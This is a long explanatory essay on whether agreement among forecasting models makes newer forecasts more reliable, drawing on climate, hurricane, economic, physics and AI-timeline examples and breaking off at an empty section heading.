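# Does convergence among models make newer forecasts more reliable than older ones? Evidence from science, economics and AI forecasting

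## The claim and how to test it fairly

Forecasters in many fields rely on models, which are sets of rules, usually computer programs, that use data about the past and present to estimate something in the future. Most fields have more than one model. Weather services compare several models of the atmosphere, economists keep rival models of growth and inflation, and in recent years a few groups have built models of when artificial intelligence (AI) will reach a stated level of ability. People tend to distrust all of a field's models when their forecasts differ widely. If the forecasts then converge, people often conclude that the field has matured and that its latest forecasts are more reliable than its older ones.

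Weather forecasting is the standard case in which that conclusion was right. In other fields it is harder to judge, because readers can see whether forecasts agree as soon as they are published but can't check their accuracy until the outcome is known.

### The inference in steps

Written out, the reasoning goes like this:

1. A field learns. It gathers more data and understands the underlying processes better.
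2. Modellers build that knowledge into their models, so the models improve.
3. Improved models give forecasts that lie closer together.
4. The forecasts have in fact drawn together, so the models have probably improved.
5. The newest forecasts are therefore more reliable than the old ones.

According to *Model spread and progress in climate modelling* (Jebeile and Barberousse, 2021), climate scientists often apply the core of this claim: they expect models to converge as they improve, and they think convergence among models with different hypotheses makes their projections more likely to be right.

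Step 3 has some merit. There is only one outcome, so forecasts that get closer to it must also get closer to each other. If two forecasts are each within 5 units of the outcome, they are within 10 units of one another. Step 4 assumes the converse, which doesn't follow, because two forecasts can be close together and both be 50 units off. Jebeile and Barberousse point to climate models that share pieces of code, and to a possible tendency among modellers to prefer results inside the consensus range. Either would make forecasts more alike without making them more accurate. They also doubt step 3, because a better model often includes more processes, and each new process is another way for models to differ.

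Some forecasters do reason this way about AI. In *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), the forecasters behind a computer model of AI progress extrapolated three measures to estimate when the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than its AI coding tools. One of them remarked that all three methods gave "basically the same answer, independently", and counted this as "some reason to be somewhat more confident". *Timelines to Transformative AI*, a survey of forecasts of AI powerful enough to transform society, reports that most of the recent median predictions it covers fall 10 to 40 years ahead, but advises caution about the similarity.

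### Three meanings of convergence

The claim is hard to test partly because "convergence" can mean three things. Different models may give similar forecasts at one time, successive forecasts of the same event may settle on one value, or the models themselves may become alike in structure, with the same equations, data or code.

An invented example shows that each can happen without the others. Three teams each forecast a town's 2030 population, in thousands, once a year from 2026 to 2028.

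| What happens | Forecasts made in 2026 | Made in 2027 | Made in 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The teams come to agree | 42, 50, 58 | 52, 55, 58 | 69, 70, 71 |
| Each team's forecast settles | 44, 53, 57 | 41, 51, 59 | 40, 50, 60 |
| The models become alike | 45, 50, 55 | 50, 58, 66 | 36, 47, 54 |

In the case where the teams come to agree, the gap between the highest and lowest forecasts shrinks from 16 to 2. Suppose the teams use unrelated methods throughout (births and deaths, housing permits, school enrolment), so their models do not become alike. Their forecasts do not settle either, since the middle one rises by 5 and then by 15. In the case where each team's forecast settles, every team revises its number less the second time than the first, but the gap widens from 13 to 20. In the case where the models become alike, all three teams have adopted the same program by 2028, but they enter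 different birth rates and keep changing them, so their forecasts fluctuate and move further apart.

Suppose the town turns out to have 50,000 people. The teams that agree closely in 2028 are all about 20,000 too high, while the forecasts from the teams that settled on different numbers average exactly 50,000. The example is contrived, but no one could have told from the forecasts alone which situation the town was in.

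Settling deserves particular suspicion because it may reflect a forecaster's reluctance to change as much as it reflects knowledge. If a forecaster uses all the available information, nobody should be able to predict the next revision, because someone who expects to raise a forecast next month should raise it now. Nordhaus and Durlauf (1984) examined about 1,200 revisions that major forecasters made between 1978 and 1982 to forecasts of the same events, and found that the forecasters absorbed news slowly, in a pattern consistent with a dislike of large, rapid changes.

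The US National Hurricane Center's annual *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) measures how wrong a forecast was separately from how much it changed between one forecast cycle and the next. Over 2023–25, the Center's Atlantic track forecasts for four and five days ahead changed less from cycle to cycle than those from one leading combination of models. Planners value that steadiness, but the two sets of forecasts were about equally accurate.

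"Convergence" is best used for forecasts that move closer together, across models or over successive dates. "Structural similarity" is a clearer term for models becoming more alike.

### Error, spread, skill and calibration

*Forecast error* is the difference between what a forecaster predicted and what happened. A forecast of 58,000 people for a town that has 50,000 has an error of 8,000. *Lead time* is the time between making a forecast and the date it is about, so a forecast for 2030 made in 2026 has a lead time of four years.

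*Spread* is how far apart a set of forecasts of the same quantity lie. The simplest measure is the range, the highest minus the lowest. Another is the variance, the average squared distance from the set's mean. For forecasts of 69, 70 and 71, the variance is (1 + 0 + 1)/3, or about 0.67. Spread can be calculated without knowing the outcome, which makes it tempting to use as a stand-in for error. It can also fall in one group of forecasters and rise in another considering the same question. In the XPT, a 2022 forecasting tournament, the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of estimates for the date of advanced AI fell by 38% among superforecasters, people with strong records in earlier tournaments, but rose by 35% among subject experts. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports these figures and says it is unclear whether the tournament's forecasts should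 be more accurate than earlier ones.

*Skill* is accuracy compared with a simple baseline, such as assuming no change or extending the trend. The Hurricane Center computes it as

$$\text{skill} = 100 \times \frac{e_b - e_f}{e_b}$$

where $e_f$ is the error of the forecast and $e_b$ the error of the baseline. Its baseline for storm tracks uses the habits of past storms and the present storm's motion, and no information about the current state of the atmosphere. A skill of zero means that the forecaster did no better than that.

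Forecast error can rise while skill stays high or even improves. Cangialosi and colleagues report that the Center's mean track error in the Atlantic in 2025 was 20 nautical miles at 12 hours and 162 at 120 hours. Skill rose from 52% at 12 hours to 72% at 48 and 60 hours, because the baseline's error grew faster than the forecasts' error over that period. Comparing years by error alone would also have suggested that the forecasters had got worse at predicting wind strength. Their wind-strength errors in 2025 were above the five-year average at every lead time, and 40–50% above it from 60 hours on. But skill stayed near its record, because the baseline's errors were up to 90% above average in a year when an unusual share of the storms strengthened very quickly.

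*Calibration* applies to forecasts stated as probabilities. A forecaster is well calibrated if events given a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time, and likewise for other percentages. The Center's 48-hour probabilities of storm formation in the Atlantic in 2025 were close to well calibrated, though storms formed somewhat more often than forecast when it gave chances of 70–90%. Calibration alone is easy to achieve. Muehlhauser (2019) points out in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* that anyone can look well calibrated by giving a fair coin a 50% chance of heads. A *reliable* forecast must be both accurate and well calibrated at a stated lead time.

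### Why newer forecasts look better

Suppose a forecast made in 2016 and another made in 2025 both predict the same quantity for 2027, and the 2025 forecast turns out closer. That is weak evidence that the models improved, because the 2025 forecast was made only two years ahead and the 2016 forecast eleven.

A newer forecast's smaller error is weak evidence of a better model, because errors tend to shrink as the target date approaches. Suppose a quantity changes each year by an independent random amount with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. The best possible forecast is then today's value, and its typical error after $h$ years is $\sigma\sqrt{h}$. That is about $3.3\sigma$ with eleven years to go and about $1.4\sigma$ with two. The newer forecast has less than half the typical error of the older one, even though both use the same model, which assumes no change.

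Economists call repeated forecasts of one date *fixed-event* forecasts, and forecasts that always look the same distance ahead *fixed-horizon* forecasts. *Prediction intervals for economic fixed-event forecasts* (Krüger and Plett, 2022) estimates how uncertain fixed-event forecasts of German economic growth are. If a forecaster in mid-September predicts 2.1% growth this year and 1.7% next year, the paper estimates that a range with an 80% chance of containing the outcome is about ±0.35 percentage points for this year and ±2 for next year. This year's range is narrower because much of the year has already happened by September.

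The same effect also narrows the spread of forecasts. Everyone who forecasts 2027 in 2025 starts from nine more years of shared history than someone who forecast it in 2016, so their answers have less room to differ. A shorter lead time can therefore bring forecasts closer together and make them more accurate, even if no model has improved.

Correcting for lead time afterwards is difficult. Krüger and Plett found that error barely changed with lead time below about 10 weeks, rose steeply between roughly 20 and 70, and then levelled off. *The perils of approximating fixed-horizon inflation forecasts with fixed-event forecasts* (2018) examines a common shortcut for converting fixed-event inflation forecasts into fixed-horizon ones. In US data, the shortcut introduced errors of about a tenth of the inflation rate and could also distort measures of how much forecasters disagreed. Shorter lead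 times do not always bring greater accuracy, either. At the CBO, the US Congress's budget office, two-year economic forecasts have not on the whole been more accurate than five-year ones. Comparing forecasts at equal lead times is therefore safer than guessing at an adjustment.

### The fair test

A fair comparison of old and new forecasts uses the same quantity, lead time and baseline for both, and scores them after the outcome is known.

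For the 2027 example, that means comparing the 2025 forecast of 2027 with a 2016 forecast of 2018. Suppose the older one missed by 10 units when a no-change baseline missed by 20, and the newer one misses by 6 when the baseline misses by 8. Error has fallen from 10 to 6, but skill has also fallen, from 50% to 25%, because the later period was easier to predict. The National Hurricane Center takes the same precaution. According to its *Forecast Verification*, it runs a baseline model alongside its official forecasts so that it can compare different storms and years.

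A single pair of forecasts proves very little, however well matched. In FutureSearch's *The best forecasters agree with themselves*, nine AI forecasting agents answered the same 1,430 yes-or-no questions, yet their accuracy was enough to tell the agents apart in only 22 of the 36 possible pairs. The number of questions needed grows roughly with the inverse square of the difference in accuracy, so detecting an improvement half as large takes about four times as many questions.

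Waiting for outcomes is slow, so researchers often use a *backtest* instead, giving a forecasting system only the information available at some past date and asking it about events since then. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) shows how later knowledge can leak into these tests. Take a question written in 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. A system that knows it is being scored in 2025 can work out that the answer is no, because a yes could not have been confirmed before 2026. At least 10% of the questions in a set from Tao and colleagues were trivial for this kind of reason. Search engines can leak later knowledge too: a search for "jan 6" limited to pages from before 2020 returns results on US politics. A new model may also do well on a backtest because it remembers what happened.

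Even the fair test does not isolate the effect of better models, because a newer forecast may also start from better observations. The Hurricane Center's track forecasts are more accurate when US coastal warnings are in force, and its staff attribute this to the extra data available then, for example from reconnaissance aircraft. Someone arguing that convergence shows better models should care where the gain came from, though someone deciding only whether to trust the newer forecast need not.

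### Forecasts decades ahead

The test is mostly unusable at long lead times. At the end of 2026, the newest twenty-year forecast anyone can score dates from 2006, so no test at that lead time can cover a model built after 2006.

Muehlhauser tried to find out how accurate past forecasts of ten or more years had been, but found it difficult to learn much from them. Some were precise enough to score, such as a 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000. Others were too vague, such as a 1964 forecast that "reliable" weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988, with no standard for how accurate they had to be. Forecasters rarely stated probabilities, and there was usually no baseline for judging how hard a correct forecast had been to make. Comparing success rates across subjects doesn't solve this, because some subjects are easier to predict than others.

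In *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) scored 5-, 10- and 25-year forecasts that experts had made in 1988 and 1997. Specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons, so long-range skill is possible on at least that subject. But the researchers chose slow-moving subjects to give the forecasters a reasonable chance of success, and the longest forecasts took 25 years to test.

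Backtesting today's AI systems over a past decade doesn't work either because, as FutureSearch notes, their training data already includes what happened. The company proposes checking instead whether a system's forecasts are consistent with one another. Among its nine agents, the more consistent ones tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.85, where 1 would be a perfect match). Consistency is a useful clue for choosing among agents, but the questions resolved within weeks or months, and nobody can yet check whether the link holds for forecasts ten years out.

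For any field whose forecasts have converged, then, there are three things to find out:

- What caused the agreement?
- Did anyone score the forecasts against outcomes?
- Did accuracy improve at equal lead time?

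## When agreement between models is evidence

Agreement between models is weaker evidence if the models tend to make the same mistakes. Simple algebra makes this precise and shows how forecasts in two fields can agree equally closely but differ greatly in accuracy.

### Error and spread in a single set of forecasts

Suppose two forecasters predict 40 and 60, and the outcome is 55. Their average forecast is 50, which misses by 5, so its squared error is 25. The individual forecasts miss by 15 and 5, so their squared errors are 225 and 25, which average 125. Each forecast is 10 away from the average forecast, so the variance is 100. The squared error of the average forecast equals the average of the individual squared errors minus the variance (25 = 125 − 100).

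The same relation holds for any set of forecasts and any outcome:

$$\text{squared error of the average} = \text{average squared error} - \text{spread}$$

This follows from splitting each forecast's error into two parts, the difference between the forecast and the average of all the forecasts, and the difference between that average and the outcome. The squared error is the sum of the squares of the two parts plus twice their product. Across all the forecasts these products cancel, because the forecasts above the average balance those below it.

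In this identity, spread is subtracted from the average individual squared error. For a given level of individual accuracy, forecasters who disagree more therefore have a more accurate average, because more of their errors cancel. When spread falls, the average forecast improves only if the average individual squared error falls by more. Suppose the forecasters at 40 and 60 talk to each other and move to 49 and 51. The spread falls from 100 to 1 and the average squared error from 125 to 26, but the average forecast is still 50, so its squared error remains 25. Both forecasters are more accurate than before, but anyone who was already using their average gains nothing.

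The identity also means that the average squared error can never be smaller than the spread. Models that disagree therefore can't all be right, though they could agree and still be wrong. *Scientific progress goes zig-zag* (2016), an essay on how scientific estimates change over time, suggests modeling the same thing in two ways, for instance with equations on paper and with a random simulation, and trusting neither answer if they disagree.

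### Many models with partly shared errors

The identity can be checked only after the outcome is known. Before then, interpreting the spread among models requires assumptions about where their errors come from.

Suppose $n$ models forecast the same quantity, and the error of model $i$ is $b + u_i$. The shared bias $b$ is the same for every model and every forecast, while $u_i$ varies from forecast to forecast, with mean zero and variance $s^2$. The errors of any two models have correlation $r$, which is 0 when their varying errors are unrelated and 1 when all the models make the same error on any given forecast.

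The error of the average forecast is $b$ plus the average of the $u_i$, so its expected squared error is $b^2$ plus the variance of that average. The variance contains $n$ terms of size $s^2$, one for each model, and $n(n-1)$ terms of size $rs^2$, one for each ordered pair of models, all divided by $n^2$. This gives

$$\text{expected squared error of the average} = b^2 + s^2\left(r + \frac{1-r}{n}\right)$$

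Each individual model has an expected squared error of $b^2 + s^2$. By the identity, the expected spread is the difference between the two, which is $s^2(1-r)(n-1)/n$. Statisticians usually get rid of the factor $(n-1)/n$ by dividing by $n-1$ rather than $n$ when they calculate a variance from a small set. With that adjustment,

$$\text{expected spread} = s^2(1-r)$$

The shared bias $b$ does not affect the spread, which is how the three teams in the town example could agree so closely and all be about 20,000 too high. A higher correlation $r$ reduces the spread but increases the error. Only a change in $s^2$ moves the spread and the error in the same direction.

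Adding models reduces error only up to a point. As $n$ grows, the term $(1-r)/n$ shrinks towards zero, but $b^2 + rs^2$ remains. With no bias, an unlimited number of models does no better than five independent ones if $r = 0.2$, or 1.25 if $r = 0.8$.

Climate statisticians have had to decide what to assume about $b$ and $r$. *On constraining projections of future climate using observations and simulations* (Sansom, Stephenson and Bracegirdle, 2019) describes two common approaches and finds neither satisfactory. The first treats each model's output as the truth plus an independent error. This sets $b$ and $r$ to zero, so the expected squared error of the models' average is $s^2/n$, and researchers could make it as small as they liked by building more models. The second treats the real climate as if it were one more model. In that case $r$ is 1/2, because the real climate's departure from the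 common centre enters every model's error and makes up half its variance. The expected squared error of a large ensemble's average would then equal the spread, so researchers could estimate it directly from the forecasts.

But all the models are built from the same limited knowledge and under the same technological constraints, so they share errors that neither approach represents. Sansom and colleagues allow for these shared errors by multiplying the models' spread by a factor of at least 1. Nobody can estimate that factor without observations of the future, so someone has to choose it. With the factor fixed, the allowance for shared errors shrinks whenever the models converge, for whatever reason.

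### Ten models that converge in two ways

Suppose ten models have no shared bias, each has an error variance of 1, and the correlation between their errors is 0.2. Their forecasts then converge, either because every model improves or because the models become more alike.

| | Error variance of each model ($s^2$) | Error correlation ($r$) | Expected spread | Expected squared error of the average |
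|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.28 |
| The models improve | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.07 |
| The models become alike | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.82 |

The two cases can't be told apart from the forecasts alone, because the spread falls from 0.8 to 0.2 in both. But the squared error of the models' average falls to a quarter of its earlier value if the models improved, and almost triples if they became alike.

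When the models become alike, each one is as accurate as it was at the start, but their average is less accurate because their errors no longer cancel. A researcher would have to score the average to notice this, because scoring the models one at a time would show no deterioration.

In real fields, models' errors probably become both smaller and more correlated. Suppose the error variance halves to 0.5 while the correlation rises to 0.6. The spread is again 0.2, but the expected squared error of the average is 0.5 × (0.6 + 0.04) = 0.32, compared with 0.28 at the start. The consensus forecast has become slightly less accurate even though every model has improved a lot.

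A shared bias makes the improvement matter less. If $b = 1$, the bias adds 1 to every figure in the error column and nothing to the spread. For the models that improved, the error of their average would then fall only from 1.28 to 1.07, even though their spread fell by three quarters.

In a single forecast, a bias shared across models looks the same as strongly correlated errors. Forecasters can tell them apart over a long series of scored forecasts, because a shared bias stays in the same direction while correlated errors change sign from one occasion to the next. They can then measure the bias and subtract it, but correlated errors are harder to correct. In fields without scored forecasts, forecasters can't measure the bias or subtract it.

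### Choosing how much weight to give each model

A simple average is not the only way to combine forecasts. In 1969 the economists J. M. Bates and Clive Granger combined two sets of forecasts of airline passenger numbers and showed that the combination could have a smaller squared error than either set alone. If two unbiased forecasts have error variances $s_1^2$ and $s_2^2$ and error correlation $r$, the best weight for forecast 1 is

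$$w = \frac{s_2^2 - r s_1 s_2}{s_1^2 + s_2^2 - 2 r s_1 s_2}$$

and forecast 2 gets the remainder, $1 - w$.

Suppose two forecasts have error variances of 1 and 4. If their errors are uncorrelated, the best weights are 0.8 and 0.2, and the combined forecast has an error variance of 0.8, so adding a much worse forecast to a good one still helps. If the correlation is 0.5, the best weight for the worse forecast is zero. If it is 0.8, the best weights are 1.33 and −0.33, and the worse forecast is useful again, but only for indicating which way the better one is wrong.

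Few people would rely on a negative weight without knowing the correlation precisely, and forecasters have to estimate it from a limited record. Elliott (2011), in *Averaging and the Optimal Combination of Forecasts*, notes that forecasters have often favoured the simple average over Bates and Granger's optimal weights because errors in estimating the weights can reduce accuracy by more than the weights improve it. Clemen and Winkler (1986) used a statistical model that allowed for dependence between the errors to combine forecasts of US national output from four major economic models, but they still kept the simple average as a benchmark.

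Different weights would not have improved the combined forecast of the ten models that became alike, because the simple average is already the best combination when every model has the same error variance and every pair has the same correlation.

### What makes models agree

Models can come to agree for at least five reasons, which affect $s^2$, $r$ and $b$ differently.

- Modellers learn more about the process. This reduces the error variance of each model and perhaps the shared bias too, though better knowledge can also mislead for a while. *Scientific progress goes zig-zag* describes cases of "negative learning", in which more data and improved models moved a consensus in the wrong direction because the models still lacked some key component. Estimates of ozone depletion, for example, swung back and forth.
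- Modellers use common data. Good new data can improve all the models at once, but any fault in the data also reaches all of them. Teams forecasting COVID-19 deaths, for instance, relied largely on the same reported counts.
- Modellers borrow components, such as the code that some climate models share. An error in a borrowed part raises $r$, or $b$ if every model contains it.
- Modellers tune to the same record. They adjust uncertain settings until each model reproduces the past, after which the models are bound to agree about the past. Two models may fit the record for different reasons, for instance if one overestimates both births and emigration and the other gets both right. Tuning then hides the difference between them until conditions change.
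- Modellers imitate one another, for instance by looking harder for mistakes in a result that is far from what others have found.

In 1912 Robert Millikan measured the charge of the electron by watching oil drops move through air. His result turned out 15 years later to be off by 0.6%, three times its stated standard deviation, because he had borrowed a faulty value for the viscosity of air. Other experimenters who used the same viscosity in the same way would have got the same wrong charge and seemed to confirm his result.

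Millikan's error is one of the opening examples in *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants* (Henrion and Fischhoff, 1986, reprinted 2002), which compares physicists' measurements of fixed quantities with later, more precise ones. In another example, six measurements of a quantity in particle physics made before 1973 agreed reasonably well, but later and more accurate measurements differed from the average of the six by about seven standard deviations. Nothing in the experimental procedures explained the discrepancy.

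Physical constants are a useful test of agreement because their true values don't change and later physicists usually find them. Constants are measured rather than forecast, so there is no lead time to correct for.

### Imitation and the speed of light

The clearest case of apparent imitation is the speed of light. *Escape from Zanzibar* (Isaac, 2022) follows its measurement through the 1930s and 1940s. In 1935 Albert Michelson's collaborators published a result based on almost 3,000 observations with a rotating mirror, and claimed higher precision than anyone before them. Over the next six years, experimenters using an electrical method got nearly the same answer. Today's value is 299,792.458 km/s.

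| Year | Experimenters | Speed (km/s) | Stated uncertainty | Amount too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1935 | Michelson, Pease and Pearson | 299,774 | ±6 | 18 |
| 1937 | Anderson | 299,771 | ±15 | 21 |
| 1940 | Hüttel | 299,771 | ±10 | 21 |
| 1941 | Anderson | 299,776 | ±14 | 16 |

These results agree too well. If the errors had been independent and of the stated size, the expected spread would have been the average of the four stated variances, about 139. The actual spread, calculated the same way as for the ten models, is 6. The squared error of their average is about 379. A physicist in 1941 could have calculated both spreads without knowing the true speed. A spread far below what the stated uncertainties imply is one of the few warnings available before the outcome is known, though it doesn't prove imitation, since the experimenters may have been cautious about their uncertainties.

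Raymond Birge, a physicist who compiled recommended values for the physical constants, put the speed of light at 299,776 ± 4 km/s in 1942. The value accepted today is about four of his standard deviations away. Looking back in 1957, he noted that eight results from six investigators using four methods had agreed about twice as well as their stated errors implied. He reasoned that a new experiment at first gives results far from the accepted value because the apparatus has many faults. The investigator, he thought, corrects these faults one by one and stops when the result is close to the accepted value.

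Suppose an experimenter's first result is 299,740. She corrects one fault, which adds 20, and then another, which adds 14. The result is now 299,774, the value everyone expects, so nothing prompts her to look for a third fault, whose correction would have added 18. Both her corrections were right and she has been entirely honest, but the third fault is still in the apparatus.

Part of the later shock came from Birge's decision to base the ±6 for the 1935 result only on the observations he judged to be good. According to Isaac, the standard deviation of all the observations was ±13.3, which would put today's value less than two standard deviations away. That would explain why physicists were too confident, but not why all the errors were in the same direction and about the same size.

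People who needed accurate distances helped to overturn the consensus. During the Second World War, British engineers guided bombers by timing radar signals, and found that Birge's speed gave systematic errors in distance. A value of 299,787.6 removed most of them. The surveyor Carl Aslakson, working on a similar American system, checked his equipment for other faults, then calculated the speed that would make his radar distances match those surveyed on the ground. He got 299,792.4. He learned afterwards that Mary Jane Camplair at the US Army Map Service had done her own analysis and got 299,792.3.

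The agreement between Aslakson and Camplair was better evidence than the earlier agreement, because both results were far from the accepted value and imitation would have pulled them toward it. A fault in the American radar system, which both analyses used, could still have skewed both results. But new laboratory measurements by other methods also gave higher values, 299,793 in 1947 and 299,792.7 in 1950. A 1951 survey still recommended an average of the old and new groups, even though the old measurements shared nearly all their errors. The next major review dropped every measurement made before Aslakson's.

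Physicists now guard against Birge's problem with *blind analysis*. Someone shifts the data by a secret amount, so the people analysing it can't tell when their result is near the accepted value and stop there. In a 2021 measurement of the magnetism of the muon, a particle like a heavy electron, an outsider slightly altered the rate of the clock that recorded the data. Six groups then analysed the data, each with a further secret shift of its own, and removed the shifts only after finishing. If groups agree under those conditions, their agreement doesn't come from imitation, but a fault in their shared apparatus could still have skewed all their results.

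### How often the stated uncertainty was too small

Henrion and Fischhoff asked whether cases like these were typical. Their main measure was the *surprise index*, the share of new results that fall more than 2.3 stated standard deviations from the old result (as defined in Hammitt and Shlyakhter, 1999, *The Expected Value of Information and the Probability of Surprise*). If errors were normally distributed and physicists had judged their size correctly, the index would be 2%.

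Among 306 estimates of particle properties, 7% were large surprises. In seven other sets of 14 to 40 estimates each, the share ranged from 7% to 57%, with a median of 14%. Hammitt and Shlyakhter summarise the range as about 10–40%. By any of these figures, large surprises were several times more common than they should have been.

Recommended values, which experts set by weighing all the measurements, did not solve the problem. They are physics's nearest equivalent to a consensus forecast and are supposed to allow for every source of uncertainty. *Cognitive Challenges in Estimating Uncertainty* (2008), a draft from the US government's climate research programme (CCSP), draws on the same study and reports that for about 25 years in the early twentieth century, the one-standard-deviation range around the recommended speed of light did not include today's best estimate. Planck's constant, Avogadro's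 number, and the charge and mass of the electron had similar histories.

Imitation can't explain all of this. Youden (1961), in *Systematic errors in physical constants*, noted that laboratories often estimated their error from repeated observations under carefully controlled conditions. Repeating an observation under the same conditions repeats any fault in the equipment or method, so a laboratory could understate its error without copying anyone. Laboratories can be overconfident whether or not their results agree, but the overconfidence is easier to notice when the results disagree.

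The record is not all bad. The Particle Data Group, which publishes the standard tables of particle properties, describes the history of its values as mostly "a dull progression toward greater precision". *Scientific progress goes zig-zag* disputes the word "dull", because several values moved far outside their original error bars. But it says that the newer constants seem to have stayed closer to their present values than the older ones did, though they may just not have had time to change.

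Estimates can become more accurate without becoming better calibrated. Shlyakhter (1994), in *Uncertainty Estimates in Scientific Models*, followed successive measurements of how long a free neutron lasts before it decays. The errors shrank over the years, but not relative to the stated uncertainties, which also shrank. Newer measurements therefore deserved more trust than older ones, but their stated uncertainties did not.

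He found the same pattern in forecasts. The US government's energy projections for 1990, made in 1983, 1985 and 1987, each gave low, middle and high figures for about 180 parts of the energy economy. The 1987 projections were somewhat more accurate than the 1983 ones, as their shorter lead time would suggest. But their ranges were also narrower, and outcomes far outside the range were about as common as before. Hammitt and Shlyakhter fitted one formula to several such records. Under that formula, the chance of missing by more than two stated standard deviations is about 25% for physical measurements and almost 50% for population and energy projections. It would be 5% if errors were normally distributed and the stated uncertainties were correct. The energy forecasters never said how likely the outcome was to fall between their low and high figures, so the researchers assumed 68%. Assuming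 a higher probability would have made the forecasts look worse.

### The dispute over robustness

Philosophers of science call a result *robust* if several different models produce it. The biologist Richard Levins summarized the argument for trusting robust results in 1966, when he wrote that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies." The lies are the simplifications in every model, which are strictly false. If models with different simplifications give the same result, the result probably doesn't depend on any one simplification.

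Much depends on whether the models are independent. In her 2011 paper *When Climate Models Agree*, the philosopher Wendy Parker looked for conditions under which agreement would make a prediction likely to be true, or at least justify much more confidence in it. She concluded that the climate models of the time had not been shown to meet them. All the models left out some processes that might matter, and many simplified others in the same way. She argued that nobody knew how much agreement supported the predictions climate scientists were still unsure about.

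Dethier, in *Contrast Classes and Agreement in Climate Modeling*, accepts that agreement is a poor guide to those predictions but thinks Parker and others have blamed the wrong thing. His argument starts from a condition in probability theory. For a hypothesis $H$ and a rival $H'$,

$$\frac{P(H \mid \text{agreement})}{P(H' \mid \text{agreement})} = \frac{P(H)}{P(H')} \times \frac{P(\text{agreement} \mid H)}{P(\text{agreement} \mid H')}$$

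The left side is the odds on $H$ against its rival after the models agree. These odds are higher than the earlier odds only if the last fraction is greater than 1, which means agreement favours a hypothesis only if agreement was more likely under that hypothesis than under its rival. This is true even if the models are not independent.

Dethier uses an example of ten models to show how little it takes for agreement to count as evidence. Each model is 1.5 times as likely to indicate that a hypothesis is true when it is true as when it is false, which is very weak evidence. If the models were independent, their agreement would multiply the odds by $1.5^{10}$, or about 58. Dethier then supposes that the models are so entangled that their agreement is explained five times as well by the hypothesis being false as by its being true. This divides the factor by five, to about 12. Someone who began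 at even odds should still end up more than 90% confident that the hypothesis is true.

He calls these assumptions pessimistic, but the result depends heavily on the factor of five. If the ten models were exact copies of one another, the right reduction would be a factor of about 38, and their agreement would be no stronger evidence than one model's result, 1.5 to 1. So the example shows that dependent models *can* provide strong evidence. Whether they do depends on where a field's models lie between independence and copying, which Parker says nobody knows.

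Dethier argues that agreement between models can't settle most open questions about climate sensitivity, the amount of warming that would follow a doubling of carbon dioxide in the air. Suppose every model puts it between 1.5 and 4.5°C. That is evidence against its being outside the range, because the two possibilities exclude each other. But every model also puts it between 1 and 5°C, so their agreement can't favour either range over the other. Researchers usually want to know which of many overlapping ranges to adopt, and for that Dethier recommends ordinary statistical methods that take account of where in a range the results fall.

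There is an exception when scientists know how wrong each method is likely to be. In the early twentieth century Jean Perrin used several methods to estimate Avogadro's number, the number of molecules in a standard quantity of a substance. He understood the experiments well enough to put limits on the error of each, so he could check which values fell within the expected error of all of them. Dethier doubts that anyone understands climate models well enough to do the same.

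His distinction is useful for forecasts that have converged. If a town has 50,000 people today and three teams predict that it will have 69,000, 70,000 and 71,000, their agreement may be decent evidence that the town will grow. It is much weaker evidence that the population will be between 69,000 and 71,000, because the same forecasts are compatible with a population anywhere from 60,000 to 80,000. People who put more trust in a newly converged forecast often want to draw conclusions about the narrow range.

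But the 1930s measurements of the speed of light are hard to explain if the main problem is overlapping hypotheses. "The speed is within 10 km/s of 299,775 km/s" and "it is not" don't overlap, yet the agreement among measurements still supported the wrong one. Dethier does allow for exceptions when there is specific evidence that a set of models is misleading, and he argues that researchers who test climate models would probably have noticed if the models tended to agree on falsehoods. That defence is reasonable for models that people test often, but it is weaker in a field where almost no forecasts have reached their target dates.

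### What convergence says about progress

The same condition applies to inferring from convergence that models have improved. The main alternative explanation is that they became alike. In the ten-model example, both produce exactly the same fall in spread, so the fall isn't evidence for one over the other.

Convergence can still be evidence that the models changed. Suppose someone initially thinks it equally likely that a field's models have improved, become alike, or done neither. They estimate the chance that forecasts would converge at 90% if the models improved, 60% if they became alike, and 10% if neither happened. After seeing the forecasts converge, they should revise the probabilities of the three cases to 56%, 38% and 6%, respectively.

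Now suppose they also learn that the error of the average forecast has fallen at equal lead time, which had an 80% chance of happening if the models improved and a 10% chance otherwise. The probability that the models improved rises to 91%. If they had known only about the fall in error, and not the convergence, it would have been 80%.

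## Weather forecasts: agreement and accuracy rose together

Meteorologists can check their models more easily than almost any other forecasters, because they publish forecasts for the whole planet every day and know within days how wrong each one was. The main forecasting centres also came to agree more closely from the late 1990s, so researchers can measure convergence and accuracy in weather forecasts side by side.

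### How a weather forecast is made

Around 1900 Cleveland Abbe and Vilhelm Bjerknes proposed forecasting the weather by calculation, starting from the present state of the atmosphere and applying the laws of physics. Bauer, Thorpe and Brunet (2015), in *The quiet revolution of numerical weather prediction*, describe how forecasting centres now do this:

1. They collect observations from satellites, balloons, aircraft, buoys and ground stations. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), an intergovernmental body, collects about 800 million a day and feeds 60 million of them into its physics-based model, according to ECMWF's *Annual Report 2025* (2026).
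2. They estimate the starting state. Observations leave gaps and contain errors, so a program combines them with a short forecast made a few hours earlier, giving more weight to whichever is likely to be more accurate. Meteorologists call this step data assimilation.
3. They run equations for motion, heat and moisture forward in small time steps. By 2015 a global model did this at about half a billion points per step. Clouds and turbulence are often too small for the grid, so approximate formulas stand in for them.
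4. They repeat the run many times from slightly different starting states, because small errors at the start can grow into large ones. The result is an ensemble.
5. When the date arrives, they score the forecast against a new estimate of the atmosphere's state and against direct measurements.

Meteorologists usually test forecasts on the height at which air pressure falls to 500 hectopascals, about half its value at sea level. That height is around 5.5 km, and a map of it shows the large-scale weather pattern. One common score is the correlation between the forecast and actual departures from the normal height. Bauer and colleagues consider a forecast useful if this correlation is above 60% and highly accurate if it is above 80%.

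### The record at equal lead times

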